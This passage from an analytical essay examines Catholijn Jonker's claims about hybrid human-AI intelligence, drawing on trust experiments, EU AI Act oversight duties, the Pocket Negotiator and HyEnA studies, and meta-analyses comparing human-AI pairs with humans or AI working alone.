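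It is less clear how to bring this about. *Building Appropriate Trust in AI* describes an experiment in which 160 people estimated the calories on a plate of food with the help of an AI agent. In the preliminary results, people trusted the agent more when its explanations stressed honesty than when they described how it reached its decisions. *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024), which Jonker co-authored, likewise found that people's trust grew and recovered better with explanations that stressed honesty. But people can say they trust an agent more without trusting it at the right moments. If an agent wins back trust after a mistake by sounding honest, but keeps making the same mistake, it could increase overreliance.

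Jonker made a more promising suggestion in the Senate. She said that anyone who brings AI into decision-making has to redesign the whole process from the first step, taking into account how the technology affects the people who work with it. For example, a benefits office could have caseworkers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. It could also insert known errors into the AI's output and measure how many the caseworkers catch. If they catch few, the office knows that they aren't effectively overseeing the AI.

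### Regulation, and technology that is hard to withdraw

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers part of this. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, which is close to the third property. However, the 1994 study suggests that being aware of overreliance does not prevent it. These duties cover hiring software, but they may not cover a diary for people with dementia unless it counts as a medical device. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest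 for uses such as hiring.

In 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, Jonker feared it would be a "killer" for small European companies, while giant companies could afford to fight the fines and drag out the lawsuits. By March 2026 she sounded more positive. She said the Act helps set conditions for using AI and, when the presenter asked, said she was in favour of regulation. These views are compatible, since she could want rules and still worry about who can afford to comply with them.

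Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, also puts human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown. But Jonker makes demands of the people and organisations around the model as well.

She has also long argued that some decisions about control need to be made before a system is in use. In 2020 she told TU Delft that ethics comes down to not doing everything just because you can, since a technology, such as asbestos, is very hard to remove once it is in place. A year later she said in the Senate that anyone who replaces people with AI or robots hands power to the companies that own the software, and that "we won't get it back".

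The asbestos comparison is too gloomy in one respect, because an office can switch off a program in seconds, while builders have to strip asbestos out of walls and roofs. The comparison fits better where AI has replaced people. A benefits office that has laid off its caseworkers can still switch off the system, but nobody is left to process the applications.

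## Do people and AI together do better than either alone?

In her September 2025 keynote abstract, Jonker claimed that in "knowledge intensive work in changing contexts", people and AI together find better solutions than either could alone. She promised her audience an example but gave no figures.

A fair test of this claim compares the scores of the person alone, the AI alone, and both together on comparable tasks. Suppose a caseworker judges 70 of 100 files correctly, the AI 85, and the two together 80. A study that left out the AI's own score would correctly show that AI helped the caseworker get ten more files right, but not that the AI alone would get five more right than the pair. Human–AI synergy requires the pair to beat 85. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) argue that an organisation should keep a joint way of working only if it beats both the person alone and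 the AI alone.

### The Pocket Negotiator

Jonker's best-known system advises one side in a negotiation. Jonker, Aydoğan and colleagues (2017) argued in *An Introduction to the Pocket Negotiator* that AI cannot handle negotiation alone, because emotions play a part and the two sides have to explore together what they want. People often don't know their own preferences until they think them through.

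The program therefore begins with the user's interests, such as family life or wealth. The user moves sliders to show how much each interest matters, and then how much each issue on the table matters for that interest. Suppose a job applicant gives family life a weight of 0.6 and wealth 0.4. For family life, working from home counts for 0.7 and salary for 0.3. For wealth, only salary counts. The program then works out how much each issue matters overall:

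- Salary: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58
- Working from home: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

An offer that rates 0.75 on salary and 0.5 on working from home has a utility, or overall score, of 0.58 × 0.75 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.645 out of 1. The user also fills in a profile of the other side, so the program can estimate what each offer is worth to both. It marks the Pareto optimal deals, which neither side could improve for itself without making them worse for the other. It suggests a bid when the user asks for one and advises when to accept or walk away, but the user makes the decision.

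For ethical reasons, Jonker left out advice to lie. A utility score can't measure that concern for honesty, since a deal won by lying would still count as a success.

In *Bidding Support by the Pocket Negotiator Improves Negotiation Outcomes* (2023), Aydoğan and Jonker had 80 students in Turkey and the Netherlands negotiate a job contract twice, once with the program's support and once without. A software agent called Deniz played the employer. The students' average utility was 0.478 without support and 0.516 with it. With support, 45 students did better, 18 did worse, and 15 did equally well, while two never reached a deal. Students also made more than twice as many Pareto-optimal offers when they had support.

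The suggested bids also came from a copy of Deniz, so a student who followed every suggestion would have let Deniz negotiate with itself. An appendix gives the score for this AI-only negotiation as 0.58. Support therefore closed just over a third of the gap between the unaided students and the AI. No student followed the advice completely, and on average they asked for a suggested bid only about twice in a negotiation. Aydoğan and Jonker suspect that students found the suggestions too hard-headed. Conceding a little may be wise with a future boss, but it gains nothing against a program, which has no feelings.

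Training also mattered. Business students who had taken a negotiation course averaged 0.544 without support, more than the 0.515 that computer science students averaged with support.

The experiment shows augmentation without synergy only for bidding, because the students received their preferences and an accurate profile of the employer on paper. Jonker and her colleagues think a person is indispensable at the stage of working these out. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2008) studied part of that stage by asking 32 people to rank holidays using several methods. Rating each property of a holiday was the most popular method and among the most accurate. Nobody seems to have tested a person and an AI working together through the whole process against an AI that interviews the user and then negotiates alone.

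### Finding the arguments in thousands of opinions

HyEnA, short for "hybrid extraction of arguments", is a better candidate for synergy. In spring 2020, 26,293 Dutch people commented on options for relaxing coronavirus restrictions. The researchers had one month to design the consultation, collect the answers and advise the government, and six experts got through the comments of only 2,237 participants. Van der Meer, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *A Hybrid Intelligence Method for Argument Mining*, on which Jonker is a co-author, analysed comments on three of the options again, using paid online workers and software:

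1. For each option, five people read 51 comments each and write down the arguments they find. Software picks clear comments that differ as much as possible from what the person has already read, so that rarer views turn up sooner.
2. Other people judge whether two arguments make the same point. Software first lines up the pairs by apparent similarity. If people decide that a pair in the middle of the line matches, the software counts every more similar pair as a match too. This saved about 60% of the comparisons. The software then groups the matching arguments.
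3. ChatGPT writes one short argument to represent each group.

To compare HyEnA with AI alone, van der Meer and colleagues used ArgKP, a program from 2020. Of the varied comments that HyEnA's readers saw, HyEnA linked 34% to an argument and ArgKP linked 16%. Many comments contain no argument, so neither could have come near 100%. Judges found about 80% of HyEnA's links correct, compared with 56% of ArgKP's. ChatGPT's summaries did not improve accuracy. Judges found 76.5% of the links correct when they saw the summaries and 78.9% when they saw the arguments people had written.

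HyEnA also did well against the experts. Both found 25 of the same arguments. HyEnA found ten more that the experts had missed, including one about young people's physical well-being, but missed five that the experts had found, including one about herd immunity.

Van der Meer and colleagues say that HyEnA needed less human effort because its workers read 765 comments, while the experts read an estimated 3,000. That comparison leaves out another 243 workers who compared 3,302 pairs of arguments and 20 more who sorted arguments by topic. HyEnA used 278 people doing small tasks in place of six experts, which may be quicker or cheaper but isn't obviously less work.

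The comparison with AI is also out of date. Van der Meer and colleagues expected large language models to do better than ArgKP, but did not test one on the whole task. They warned that such a model might invent arguments or misrepresent marginalised groups, which are good reasons to check its output. But a current model can read all 36,781 comments on the three options, and HyEnA's lead over a program from 2020 is weak evidence of how it would compare with such a model.

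Some workers said that reading the comments had given them more sympathy for other people's concerns, a benefit that does not depend on the software. In a public consultation, that sympathy is valuable in itself, but it would do more for Dutch democracy if the readers were Dutch citizens. These workers were recruited online and read the comments in machine translation.

### The wider evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human–AI pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). The effect size *g* is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. For example, if pairs average 74 points, people alone average 70 and the spread is 10, *g*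 is 0.4.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. In one experiment, people were better than the AI at identifying birds, and the two together did better still. With the same set-up, people were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the two together did worse than the AI alone.

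This meta-analysis offers only thin evidence that people and AI do well together on creative tasks, though readers often draw that conclusion from it. The average effect for tasks such as writing or making images was positive (*g* = 0.19), but it came from only 34 of the 370 results and could easily be zero. There is clearer evidence that creative tasks went better than decisions, where pairs did worse than the stronger of the two working alone (*g* = −0.27).

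These experiments mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October 2026 with 420 papers on generative AI. Pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, so the rest can't be used to test Jonker's claim. Synergy was higher where people and AI divided the work, for instance by taking different subtasks. That comparison is exploratory, since those experiments may also differ in other ways.

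If this pattern holds, pairing people with AI will go from helping to hurting on more tasks as AI improves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly concludes that, for decisions with checkable answers, human input has repeatedly made results worse where AI is already stronger, unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration.

Jonker can reply that most experiments give partners no chance to get to know each other. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 tasks, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback. When people received the AI's explanations without feedback, pairs did worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.31). When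 people received both explanations and feedback, pairs tended to do better than that partner (*g* = 0.30), although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

This fits Jonker's view that person and machine should learn from their exchange, and it gives a reason why explanations alone have disappointed. But none of the experiments tested the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants. Feedback is also scarce in some of the places that need it most, such as a benefits office, which may never find out that it wrongly turned somebody away.

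Recent results differ between fields. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed 8,723 clinicians' judgments of chest X-rays or possible melanomas, made with and without AI. In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored better on average than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. For melanomas, adding explanations to the AI's advice slightly lowered the clinicians' scores. In Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues' *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, researchers checked whether they could reproduce published social science, and those with AI assistance did no better than those without it.

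The best evidence for Jonker's argument comes from programming. Khosravi and Huo cite a 2026 benchmark, designed for collaboration, on which people and AI agents solved far more tasks together than either did alone.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Negotiating a job contract (utility) | 0.478 | 0.58 | 0.516 |
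| Programming benchmark | 18.89% | 0.67% | 31.11% |

The programming result meets the stricter requirement in the definition of hybrid intelligence, reaching goals that neither people nor AI could reach alone. Working separately, the person and the AI would have solved at most 18.89 + 0.67 = 19.56% of the tasks between them. Together they solved 31.11%, so they must have solved some tasks that neither could solve alone. But this result depends heavily on the choice of tasks and agent, because the AI alone solved under 1%. An agent that could solve half the tasks alone would leave much less for a partner to add.

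### Storm tracks and research assistants

Hurricane forecasting is the kind of work Jonker's claim covers, since it is knowledge-intensive and done in changing conditions. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths more accurately on average than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts did.

The official forecast already combines people and AI. Forecasters at the center consult a range of models, and have used AI models since June 2025. This combination did worse at predicting storm paths than one of the models alone. The comparison is slightly unfair to forecasters, because they must decide which model to trust before they know which will do best, but this becomes less of an excuse each season that the same model does best.

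AI now also does much of the work of the research assistant that Jonker described to TU Delft in 2020, when she thought an AI co-author was "still quite some way off". For *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents searched for papers, judged which ones qualified and extracted the data. Vaccaro and colleagues also used generative AI to help write the paper. They checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. They did not run the review with people alone or with AI alone, so the case can't show what people and AI gained by working together.

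The paper still follows the usual convention and names only its three human authors, who took full responsibility for its content. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises academic journals, holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. On this view, an AI could supply every idea in a paper and still not qualify, so the shortage of AI co-authors is weak evidence of how capable AI research assistants have become.

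### What the scores leave out

The strongest defence of Jonker's claim is that decisions need people's values and local knowledge, which an accuracy score does not measure. In the 2025 abstract, she said that human expertise can bridge the gap between the knowledge in foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT) and the context in which people use them. For example, if a benefits file shows that an applicant missed three appointments, the caseworker may know that the bus to the office stopped running that month.

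Vaccaro and colleagues accept part of this. They wrote in 2024 that their conclusions apply only to the kinds of performance researchers had measured, and that comparing a human-AI pair with the person alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They also left out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, so their average cannot refute the more ambitious half of the definition of hybrid intelligence.

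In the Pocket Negotiator example, Deniz's score of 0.58 is meaningful only because somebody first specified what the applicant valued. If a real applicant sets the slider for family life too low, the AI will negotiate a contract that scores well but makes them unhappy.

But under this argument, people need a say over the goal and don't have to take every step towards it. The applicant could set the sliders and let Deniz do the bidding. Jonker and her colleagues themselves suggested in 2017 that the program could do most of the negotiating and occasionally discuss its progress with the user. Automated negotiators can exchange about 3,000 bids on a problem of ordinary size, far more than any person would have patience for.

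An AI can also use local knowledge once someone records it, such as a caseworker's note that the bus stopped running. The caseworker's advantage lasts where circumstances keep changing or where people will tell a caseworker things they would not tell a machine. HyEnA's workers had no such advantage, since they needed no special knowledge of the Netherlands. They contributed a general understanding of language, which is where AI has since improved most.

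Organisations could test the defence on their own work. Khosravi and Huo propose that an organisation already using people and AI together redo one random sample of cases with the person alone and another with the AI alone. Their method assigns more reruns to the comparison that is harder to settle, and fewer where reruns are expensive. If redoing a case with a person costs 25 times as much as redoing it with AI, the organisation would redo a fifth as many cases with a person as with AI, other things being equal.

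Scoring would be the difficult part for a benefits office. The AI should receive the caseworkers' notes, or the test will measure access to information rather than judgment. A panel that doesn't know who made each decision should judge it against the applicant's full circumstances, including the applicant's own account. If the panel looks only at the file, it will mark down the caseworker for using knowledge the file lacks, such as the information about the bus.
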